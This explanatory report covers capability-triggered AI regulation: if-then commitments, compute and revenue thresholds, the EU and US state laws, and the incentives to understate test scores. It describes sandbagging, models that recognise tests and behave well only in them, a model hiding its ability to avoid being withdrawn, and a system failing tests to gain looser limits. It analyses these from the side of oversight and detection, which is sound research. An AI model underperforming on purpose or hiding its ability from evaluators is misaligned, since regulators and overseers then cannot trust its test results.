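# Gaming, Mismeasurement and Mistimed Thresholds in Capability-Triggered AI Regulation

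## How a capability trigger works

A capability trigger is a rule that imposes duties on the developer of an AI model once tests show that the model can do a specified thing, such as help an amateur build a weapon or break into a protected computer network. The duty may be a safety review, tighter security or a delay in release. Leading AI companies began to write such rules for themselves in late 2023. Since then, the European Union and three American states have passed laws that refer to a model's abilities, though mostly through proxies that are easier to measure. In June 2026, the US president ordered a voluntary scheme based on a test of models' hacking skill.

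A capability trigger is attractive because it leaves harmless models unregulated, and legislators don't have to guess which company will produce a dangerous one, or when. But whether the duties apply depends on someone's measurement of the ability, which the developer can influence and which can be wrong even if nobody cheats. The threshold, meaning the measured level at which the trigger takes effect, can also be set so that the duties apply too early or too late.

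### From the danger to the duty

A law might require a government review before the release of any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. The concern is that people with little skill will use such a model to break into hospitals, banks or power companies. No one can test for that directly without letting it happen, so the law uses the tasks as a substitute. Each task is a practice computer system with a planted weakness, and the model succeeds if it gets in and retrieves a hidden file. The developer, an agency, or a laboratory hired by one of them must run the test and rule on whether the model has reached the threshold of 50. If the ruling is that it has, the release must wait for the review.

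A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets at each task, how long it may work, which software tools it can use, and whether engineers have given it extra training on similar problems. Getting a model to show its full ability in a test is called elicitation. With one attempt per task and no tools, the model in the example might score 41; with ten attempts and a good set of tools, it might score 58. A developer that runs the test itself and has a launch date to keep could report the 41 and escape the review without lying. It could go further and train the model to fail on anything that resembles the test. Specialists use the term sandbagging when a model scores below its true ability, whether the developer arranged it or the model held back without anyone's instruction.

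The test can give the wrong result even when nobody cheats. If the 100 tasks are a random draw from a much larger stock, a model that would solve 55% of that stock, and is therefore above the threshold, will still solve fewer than 50 of the 100 about 13% of the time. This is a missed crossing, or false negative. A model that would solve only 45% of the stock has roughly an 18% chance of scoring 50 or more, and its developer then faces a review. If the model does not in fact pose the danger, the review is a false alarm, or false positive.

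Using four times as many tasks would halve the typical chance error, from about five percentage points to two and a half. It would not correct the errors that arise when honest testers have not yet found the best way to prompt a new model, or when practice systems differ from real ones. One model may recall the answers because the practice tasks were in its training data, while another may fail because of the exercise's format even though it could break into a real network.

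Even with a perfect test, a threshold can trigger review too late or too early. If models start to be of real use to criminals at 35 tasks, a threshold of 50 lets dangerous models out until the industry gets from 35 to 50. If the danger starts at 80, a whole generation of models goes through review unnecessarily. Legislators can deliberately leave a safety margin by setting the threshold below the level they fear, but a wide margin causes more false alarms. The date of the test also matters. A test just before release does not cover the months in which the developer's own staff already use the model. And a model that scored 45 at launch may score 60 six months later, once somebody has built better tools around it.

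### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, explained rules of this kind to readers outside the field. If a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays release, or even further development, until they are. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies that adopted it, so his paper presents an advocate's case.

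His worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is what he calls a tripwire capability: the model can advise a malicious person in conversation well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a substantial chance might mean more than 10%. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

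To settle whether a model has reached the tripwire, researchers would have to recruit novices, give some of them the model, ask them all to make the weapon, and compare the groups. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky ranks easier substitutes. Novices could attempt the hardest stages in a laboratory with a harmless proxy. A human expert could play the part of a future model in a chat window, which would show researchers where advice helps most. The lowest-ranked substitutes are quick tests of whether a model can answer questions about chemistry and biology, which made up most of the testing companies did in 2024.

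The quick tests can show that a model is clearly below a threshold, which is called a rule-out, but they cannot show that it has crossed one. They are easier than making a weapon, so a model that does badly on them very probably cannot guide a novice through the real thing. A model that does well may still be unable to, since giving textbook answers is much easier than supervising months of laboratory work. The hacking law has the same limitation, because a score of 10 nearly settles the matter but a score of 50 is open to dispute. Karnofsky's remedy is a safety margin, which he calls a buffer. He wants the protections to come into force when tests suggest that the tripwire is near, without waiting for proof that a model has crossed it. He also wants experienced people to do the elicitation, with enough time and resources to get the best performance out of the model.

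By September 2024 three companies had published such policies, and sixteen had announced that they would. OpenAI graded its models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk and allowed release only if they were at "medium" or below after accounting for safeguards. Anthropic defined a series of "AI safety levels" with increasingly strict security and safety measures. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" but left the protections at each level to be decided case by case.

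Companies were probably willing because a commitment about a capability that no model yet has requires little beyond testing. It also helps managers plan. If they expect the capability in three years, they know how long they have to hire security engineers. Anthropic reported that its commitments had forced several teams to speed up hiring. Karnofsky also hoped that companies would compete to build the protections that would allow them to release stronger models.

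Lawmakers had a different reason to support if-then rules. People who expect dangerous models soon and people who never expect them can both vote for such a rule, because the second group thinks it will only require some tests. Karnofsky also presented the company policies as trial runs for regulation. Companies would find out which tests and protections were workable, standards bodies and auditors would follow, and legislators could then write rules based on what had worked, perhaps after as little as two years. In 2024 he thought it was too early for legislators to prescribe specific commitments.

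He concedes that voluntary promises will not stop companies from racing toward a large market, and he doubts that any test can fully rule out a dangerous ability. The argument from compromise has another weakness, which he does not dwell on. The two camps can agree on the rule only because they have postponed their disagreement. It returns as a dispute over whether a given score crosses the threshold, when the company already has a finished product to sell.

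### Ability, compute and company size

A threshold on ability, such as the 50 hacking tasks, is the only kind that measures something close to the danger, but it is also the hardest to check. The developer has the weights, the internal tools, the training records and the staff who know the model best. An outsider with an ordinary customer account tests a version that refuses many dangerous requests, and learns little about what the model could do without those refusals. An agency would need special access to verify the developer's score, and would have to repeat much of the testing. There is also no score until there is a model to test, so a company starting to train one cannot be sure whether the rule will apply.

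A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single calculation on numbers with a decimal point. If 20,000 chips each sustain 400 trillion operations a second, the cluster performs 8 × 10^18 operations a second. It passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about two weeks and the American states' threshold of 10^26 after nearly five months. The developer has the exact logs. A cloud company that rents out the chips has its own record of chip-hours, and an outsider who learns the number of chips and the length of the run can make a fair estimate. The developer also knows the figure early, because training takes considerable planning and companies allocate the computing resources up front, according to Recital 112 of the EU's AI Act (in the copy hosted by the law firm Hannes Snellman). Critics of compute thresholds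 start with the objection that the count does not measure ability.

A company-size threshold measures the developer rather than the model. Annual revenue is the easiest figure to verify because auditors and tax authorities already examine it. The threshold is meant to spare small firms. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, the leading edge of AI development. It also acknowledges that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation. New York's original bill also required more than $100 million in computing costs for a model, but the final version dropped that test to match California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

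SB 53 lists criteria for a good legal definition, and they help explain why statutes rely on compute and revenue. Each year, starting no later than January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training begins that the law will cover them, how simple that determination is, and whether outside parties can verify it. Revenue does well on all three criteria and compute does fairly well, but a capability threshold does badly on all of them, however much more relevant it is.

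### The rules in December 2026

The EU's law is formally based on capability. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is classed as "with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which evaluators are to assess with suitable technical tools. The law treats compute as evidence, presuming that a model above 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models and that the models in the class may change over time. Article 51, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also allows the Commission to amend the thresholds.

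A developer has to notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that its model will meet it. It may then contest the presumption that the model presents a systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), it must show from the model's capabilities that the model does not present such a risk. The problems with elicitation return at this stage, because a developer contesting the presumption gains from low scores.

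The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the factors the Commission must weigh, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the amount of compute. Article 55, quoted in the compliance guide *GPAI models*, requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate and adversarially test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Article 101 of the Act sets the fines.

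California, New York and Illinois use the same template for their frontier AI laws, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes as an apparently coordinated set. California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Other frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they need not set capability thresholds. Crowell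 & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the developer is located.

Only California's law is in force. The New York State Senate gives January 1, 2027, as the RAISE Act's effective date. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same date for the Illinois act, whose framework and audit duties start a year later.

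The only federal measure is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which relies on a classified test of hacking ability. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the administration had still not published the accompanying framework.

| Rule | Trigger | Who measures | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
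| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, with a presumption above 10^25 FLOP; or designation by the Commission | Developer counts compute and notifies; Commission rules on objections and designates | Evaluate and adversarially test the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Developer, which also sets and tests its own capability thresholds | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
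| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Developer, as in California; a new state office receives reports | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as California | Developer, as in California; an independent auditor checks compliance yearly from 2028 | Similar to New York, with framework and audit from 2028 | Same as New York |
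| US Executive Order 14409 | Classified benchmark of cyber capabilities | Federal agencies; the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold | None: developers may give the government access up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | None |

None of the four statutes sets a hacking score or any other test result at which duties begin. Direct capability triggers appear mainly in the companies' own policies and in the executive order, which expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The state laws still affect the company policies indirectly. A large developer's published framework must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and a developer that fails to comply with its own framework is liable to a civil penalty. The statutes define a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,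 or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such published frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws.

In the hacking example, California's SB 53 would give the developer discretion over both the test and the threshold. The company chooses the tasks, sets the threshold at 50, runs the test and publishes a summary of the result. If its next model looks likely to reach 50, it may raise the threshold to 70, provided that it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption would probably cover a developer that honestly failed to detect that its model had crossed the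 threshold, and a prosecutor might struggle to show that it does not also cover the score of 41 from a test without tools. From 2028, the Illinois act adds an auditor who has no financial interest in the developer and has access to unredacted documents. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements, but the act does not require the auditor to run the hacking tasks again.

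## What theory predicts about gaming, missed crossings and timing

### The incentive to score low

A legal threshold makes one point on a test worth far more than any other. In the hacking example, progress from 30 tasks to 49 costs the developer nothing, but the fiftieth task brings a government review and a delayed launch. If the model can really solve 50 or more, the developer gains by getting it to score 49 whenever

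C > L + pF

where C is the cost of the duty, L is the business lost by scoring low, p is the chance of getting caught, and F is the fine.

Suppose, for illustration, that the review costs the developer $40 million in delayed sales, each point missing from the published score costs it $2 million in lost customers, and it has a 10% chance of being caught if it understates the score. New York caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, so the expected penalty is at most $100,000. A developer whose model would score 58 in a full test loses $18 million in customers by reporting 49, but avoids the $40 million delay. Understating is profitable for every true score from 50 to 68, so an outsider who plotted the published scores of many models would see a cluster at 49 and a gap above it.

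The fine would have to exceed $220 million to deter the developer with the 58. New York's original maximums were far lower, at $10 million and $30 million according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The EU's ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover might be enough. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $600 million. At a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is $60 million, which is more than the review costs.

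All this assumes that scoring low is an offence. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), the state can fine a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. A weak test that the developer describes accurately may be none of these, and then p is close to zero no matter how much the regulator finds out. A thorough test takes skilled engineers weeks, so a weak test also saves the developer money.

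Developers also have reasons to keep scores high. They like to advertise high scores, and researchers usually need a benchmark improvement to publish a paper, as *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes. If each point in the example were worth more than $40 million in sales, no developer would give up even one. General programming skill could be worth that much, but skill at making pathogens has few legitimate buyers, so L is near zero there. A developer may also be able to avoid this tradeoff between low scores and sales. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) cites experiments in which models did badly on tests of dangerous abilities but kept their general benchmark scores.

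If 30 employees know about the understatement and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it, the probability of detection, p, rises to 60%. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers and giving outside evaluators a legal safe harbour. Both measures would raise p. But at 60%, the expected value of a $1 million fine is still only $600,000, so whistleblowers deter a developer only if exposure costs it much more than the fine, for example through lost government contracts.

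Customers can also run the test themselves and get a score of 58, but the developer can reply that both scores are genuine and that the customer used better tools. Customers run into the model's refusals, and they cannot test a model that the developer uses only in-house. These pressures are probably enough for an ability that customers pay for and can easily check. They are weak for weapons skills, so the regulator would need large fines or its own access to the model.

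### What formal models add

Tax theory predicts a pile much like the one at 49. In the model of *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026), the tax agency audits firms that report profits below a cutoff, and more profitable firms report exactly the cutoff, the lowest figure that avoids an audit. Firms can also escape by misclassifying themselves if the agency leaves some class of firm unchecked. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes similar tactics under the EU's AI Act. A developer can tune its model to underperform on benchmarks. It can use a large model above the compute threshold to train a smaller one below it. It can also spread training over so many devices that the total compute becomes very hard to measure, which gives it an excuse for not knowing that it had crossed the threshold.

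Making the rule more precise can increase the clustering. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates markets of 80 firms that learn by trial and error which of seven strategies pays best, from overcompliance to open violation, and copy profitable rivals. The share of firms that settled just inside the legal limit was 36.7% under a vague rule and 41.1% under a precise, machine-readable one, and the paper's index of consumer harm rose from 0.175 to 0.202. When the regulator adjusted the threshold and the audit rate in response, the harm index fell slightly, to 0.194, but the clustering hardly changed.

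Combining random variation in the audits with a check on actual harm did better. With the same audit budget, it cut the clustering by 3.2 percentage points and brought harm down to 0.177. Most of the gain came from the check on harm, without which harm went back up to 0.197. He chose the payoffs by hand, so the simulation shows that the mechanism is possible but not how common it is. The remedy is also difficult to carry over to AI, because a check on harm works only once harm has occurred, and capability triggers are meant to prevent catastrophes that must not happen even once.

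A checklist of several thresholds creates another loophole. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) imagine a regulator that charges an entry fee and issues licences whose value depends on test results, so that a provider with a bad model expects to lose money and stays out. They prove that such a scheme can deter every bad provider without turning away a good one only if any random mixture of failing models also fails (and, as a technical condition, the set of failing models includes its boundary). A ceiling on one average score satisfies this requirement, but a checklist usually doesn't.

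Suppose a law covers any service that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks or at least 50 of 100 biology tasks. One model scores 80 on hacking and 10 on biology, and another scores 10 on hacking and 80 on biology. A service that sends each request to one of them at random averages 45 on both tests, so the law doesn't cover it, even though a hacker only has to repeat a request a few times to reach the stronger hacking model. To close the loophole, the regulator would have to cover every service whose two scores add up to 50 or more. That would include a service that runs a single model scoring 30 on each test, with no gaming involved.

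The effect of a threshold also depends on which firms it applies to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety threshold on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe.

Bergemann and colleagues consider an AI system that understates its own ability. In their model, the system chooses how large an action to take and is biased toward taking too large an action. The right size depends on circumstances that only the system observes. The human sets a cap, which should be tighter for a more biased system. Suppose a weaker system can act up to 0.8 and has a bias of 0.1, and a stronger one can act up to 1 and has a bias of 0.3. A human who knew these values would let the weaker system use its full 0.8 and hold the stronger one to 0.7. The stronger system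 can therefore get the looser cap by failing tests it could pass.

In theory, a set of permissions gets honest test results only if the permissions never shrink as demonstrated ability rises. A capability trigger shrinks them by design. If stronger systems are also more biased, the human can do no better than set one cap for all of them, so the tests add nothing. If stronger systems are better aligned, permissions can grow with demonstrated ability and testing works as intended. The argument requires a system that foresees the consequences of its score and wants more freedom, a description that fits developers whether or not it fits their current models.

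### Why tests find crossings late

A test gives only a lower bound on ability because, as Bergemann and colleagues write, abilities can be "concealed but not counterfeited". A model that solves 41 tasks can solve at least that many, provided that the answers were not in its training data. It may have reached its limit, or it may be able to solve 58 with better tools, or 90 if it is holding back.

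Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that a low score shows a lack of ability only if two further assumptions hold. The test tasks must be necessary steps toward the harm, so that a model that fails them has no other route to it, and the evaluators must have brought out the model's full ability. Karnofsky's rule-outs depend on both assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could sometimes justify them for misuse by criminals, if the evaluators get more access than criminals will have, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. They see no way to justify either assumption for an AI system acting on its own, because evaluators would have to find the true limit of its ability, and the system might find routes to harm that no human would think of.

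Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, calculate how far a model is likely to pass a threshold before tests show it. They put all dangers on a single scale, y, and order the tests along it. They assume that any test aimed above the model's true ability fails, which rules out false alarms. The evaluators' estimate of that ability is the highest level at which a test succeeds. Test sensitivity, r(y), is the rate per unit of the scale at which tests reveal an ability at level y, ignoring tests for higher levels.

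To find the chance of a missed crossing, take the stretch from the threshold y* up to the model's true ability y and cut it into thin slices. In a slice of width du at level u, the tests reveal the ability with probability r(u)du and miss it with probability 1 − r(u)du. Multiplying the chances of a miss across all the slices gives exp(−∫r(u)du), with the integral running from y* to y. If sensitivity has the same value k everywhere, the chance of detecting the crossing is

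1 − exp(−k(y − y*)).

If k is 2 per unit, for example, the tests have a 63% chance of detecting the crossing by the time the model is half a unit past the threshold, and an 86% chance by one full unit. The average overshoot at detection is 1/k, or half a unit. If ability rises by one unit a year, the average detection lag is six months. If progress is twice as fast, the lag falls to three months, which may look like better testing, but the average overshoot is still half a unit.

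In their illustration, Bova and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, and ability rises by one unit per time step. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. The expected lag in detecting the crossing is 0.5 steps for the better set and 1.5 for the worse one, which also misses the crossing almost 10% of the time. They then cut sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as if the evaluators had no money for harder tests. The better set now misses about 10% of crossings and the worse set 40%. Among the crossings the worse set does detect, the average lag falls to 1.27 steps, so anyone who counted only those would think the testing had improved. If the threshold is raised into the thinly tested range, both sets miss more than 80% of crossings.

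Competition between developers can cause this thinning out. In another simulation, spending on new tests starts high and drops quickly as the commercial rewards grow. The early tests keep the estimate accurate for a while, and its error shrinks. Then the models become too capable for the tests to measure, and the error jumps just past the threshold, leaving little chance of detecting the crossing. A regulator looking only at the results up to then would have had good reason to trust the tests. Competition also leaves less time to build difficult tests before the next release. If it leads to fewer and larger jumps between models, it also gives evaluators less warning.

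Uncertainty about the pace of progress makes it hard to know which tests to build. If evaluators concentrate on levels just above their last estimate, and that estimate was too low, each new set of tests falls further behind the models. If they prepare only for a distant threshold, they cannot see models approaching it, and funders may take the lack of warnings to mean there is little to worry about. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between near and distant levels. They also warn that a late start costs more, because evaluators have to do the same work in less time and with less idea of which levels to test.

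Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. Dangers may come from a combination of abilities that no single scale captures. Real tests also produce false alarms, and taking the highest result from many tests makes them more likely. With 20 independent tests, each with a 2% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33%. No one has measured k, either. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and found no straightforward way to turn the results into sensitivities.

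The formula fails most seriously when the developer or the model resists the test. A developer that withholds good tools might lower k from 2 to 0.5, which raises the average overshoot from half a unit to two units, or two years at one unit a year. The problem is worse if the model gets better at hiding its capabilities as they grow. If k starts at 2 and halves with every half unit beyond the threshold, the chance of detection never exceeds 76%, however capable the model becomes. Bova and colleagues discuss such resistance as a barrier to testing but leave it out of their equations.

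*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows why it matters whether an AI can tell a test from real use. In the paper's example, a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant wants to plant security flaws, and runs it on 1,000 test tasks. If a malicious assistant would plant flaws in 1% of tasks, in tests and real use alike, 1,000 clean results reduce the probability that the assistant is malicious to below 1 in 20,000. But if a malicious assistant can recognise the tests, it will behave well in all of them, and the probability stays at 50% after 1,000 clean results.

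Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) partly addresses this problem. It models a system that hides its ability to avoid being withdrawn by its evaluators, and proposes a statistical test for signs of hiding in the sequence of results, which requires no access to the system's internals. The test depends on the system roughly following the strategy the paper assumes.

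### How wide the safety margin must be

Because tests find crossings late, the safety margin has to cover the overshoot before detection and the progress made while the developer builds safeguards. With k = 2, progress of one unit a year and three months to build the safeguards, the overshoot averages 0.5 units and the progress during building adds 0.25, for a total of 0.75 units.

That margin would often be too small, because 37% of crossings overshoot by more than the average. To cover 95% of crossings, the regulator must allow for an overshoot of ln(20)/k, or about 1.5 units, which brings the total margin to about 1.75 units. The table repeats the calculation for other sensitivities. All the figures are illustrative.

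| Test sensitivity k (per unit) | Average overshoot | Margin for the average case | Margin for 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 units | 2.25 units | 6.2 units |
| 2 | 0.5 units | 0.75 units | 1.75 units |
| 4 | 0.25 units | 0.5 units | 1 unit |

With a margin of 1.75 units, a developer crosses the threshold 21 months before its models become dangerous. On average it has safeguards in place after nine months, a year before they are needed. Doubling the sensitivity of the tests would shorten the 21 months to 12 without reducing protection, so developers who complain about early triggers have a reason to pay for better tests.

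The calculation also assumes that ability grows smoothly and that warning signs appear before dangerous abilities do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can predict the gap between an early-warning ability and the dangerous one, or be sure that a gap exists. The two abilities might emerge together from a common cause. If one generation of models gains two units over the previous one, it can exceed a margin of 1.75 units before anyone runs a test.

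Three months may be far too short for some safeguards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk that humans lose control of AI and a limit on how long development is delayed. Its inputs are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describe an 18-month run from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Without protection, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the developer devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months that a one-year delay would allow. A developer that needed that long and kept advancing by one unit a year would have to add 1.4 units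 to the margin for building safeguards, instead of a quarter of a unit.

Gan finds that both promises can be kept if safety research is at least moderately productive. A developer could do the safety research first and then catch up with the original schedule, because by then it would have more computing power. In one version of this plan, where safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service. Timing matters a great deal because a pause that starts after the risk has passed the ceiling cannot undo the months already spent above it. The percentages are only as reliable as the forecasters' judgments, and Gan stresses that no one has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

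### Acting before the evidence is in

Regulators will rarely know whether a model is dangerous when they have to decide whether to impose safeguards. Decision theory has a standard rule for how sure they need to be. Suppose that imposing safeguards on a harmless model does 1 unit of harm, and leaving a dangerous model without them does 19. If the probability of danger is P, imposing safeguards does (1 − P) × 1 units of harm on average, and waiting does P × 19. Imposing them does less harm on average when P exceeds 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. In general, the regulator should act when the probability of danger exceeds the harm from a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms from a false alarm and a miss.

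The rule also shows how much a clean test should affect a regulator's decision. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is half a unit past a dangerous level and a 90% chance that it is safe. If a test with k = 2 finds nothing, the probability of danger falls to 3.9%, and the regulator does not need to require safeguards. If the starting probability was 20%, a clean test lowers it only to 8.4%, and the safeguards should still apply. If the model can recognise the test and hide its ability, a clean result changes nothing, so a starting probability of 10% is already enough to require safeguards. These numbers are again illustrations. In a real dispute, the developer would argue that false alarms deserve a weight above 1, and its critics would argue that a miss deserves a weight above 19.

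Under this rule, a regulator decides once, on the evidence available. In reality the regulator can wait and learn more, but may lose control of the technology in the meantime. David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes the first half of it: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". The second half is that by the time everyone can see the need, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, and favoured governing in ways that could adapt to new evidence.

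*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the case for strong intervention can weaken as information improves, because a late intervention may no longer work. The decision rule gives the same result. If acting now would avert a loss of 19, a 5% chance of danger justifies acting. If by next year so many people have copied the model that acting would avert a loss of only 1, the regulator would need a probability of danger above 50%.

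The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Abilities can improve suddenly, while good evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. Bengio and colleagues explain in the 2026 edition that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The 2025 edition suggested that early-warning systems might ease the dilemma, including rules that require specific protections when new evidence of risk appears. Capability triggers are rules of this kind, but they can help only if tests produce the evidence in time, and the 2026 edition reports that testing before release has become less reliable.

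*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. It proposes that the first AI rules should be ones that produce evidence, and sets out 15 goals for them. The decision rule also supports starting with such rules. If a duty to report test results costs a tenth as much as full safeguards, a regulator should impose it at a probability of about 0.5%, well below the 5% that justifies the safeguards. A law could therefore have several triggers, with cheap duties starting early and expensive ones later.

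Anton Leicht is more sceptical of the whole approach. In *A Moving Target*, he writes that any condition in an if-then law will be either so vague that companies cannot tell when it applies, such as the ruling of an expert panel, or so specific that they can manipulate it. The way companies allocate computing power is no better as a signal, because the same chips serve many purposes and so reveal little about what companies will build. Effects on jobs or growth are easier to measure but may appear only after a sudden jump in ability. He adds that politicians get little credit for a law that does nothing for years. Writing in 2025, he concluded that it was too early for comprehensive regulation, though not for transparency rules. His objection to specific tests is serious, but it applies less to a reporting duty, because C is small and the developer has little to gain by gaming it.

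Legislators can also plan for thresholds to go out of date. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and say that governments need ways to replace the measure as well as the number attached to it. Replacing the measure makes gaming harder if the new one tracks the danger more closely. Changing only the number does little in He's simulation, because firms learn where the new threshold is.

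In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) propose a gradual limit instead of a single threshold. In their model, a firm and a regulator learn about a technology by scaling it up, which may do irreversible harm, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and it may care less about harm or gain more from success than the public does. The regulator caps how far the firm may scale up by each date and revises the cap as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this cap gives the public the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm privately knows and however far its interests differ from the public's in these ways. When a firm chooses to stay below the cap, the public benefits too. They also prove that, of the policies that offer this guarantee, only the cap gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later.

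The firm cannot loosen the cap by understating an ability, because the cap does not depend on a score that the firm reports about its own AI model. But the regulator must be able to observe the technology's scale and enforce the limit. For AI, scale would probably mean training compute or the number of users, so the weakness of proxies would apply here too. The theoretical model also includes only one firm, so a cap that is ideal in the model could in practice let a competitor in a country without a cap take the lead.

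## Experiments on detecting deliberate underperformance

A fine deters a developer from understating a model's score only if the developer is reasonably likely to be caught. That depends on whether an evaluator can tell a weak model from a strong one that scores low on purpose. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues defined sandbagging for AI models and showed that a prompt can make a language model selectively underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. Researchers have since built underperforming models and asked evaluators to find them.

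In almost every experiment so far, researchers trained or instructed the model to do badly. These experiments therefore represent cases where a developer deliberately lowers a model's scores, and the model does not have to work out for itself how or why to underperform. A model that held back unprompted would probably have to recognise the test, conclude that a high score was unwelcome and choose which questions to get wrong. It might leave signs of this in the reasoning it writes before answering.

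### The 2025 auditing game

The fullest test of evaluators is a game that Taylor, Black and colleagues reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025). They work at Anthropic, the research nonprofit FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. One team of three or four people prepared five models. A second team of the same size evaluated them without knowing which ones underperformed, or how many.

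The evaluators also received the models' scores on a set of tests: reasoning puzzles, programming, graduate-level science questions, hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe. For each model and test, they had to estimate the probability that the model was underperforming. They could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model they knew to be honest, but not with the other four models.

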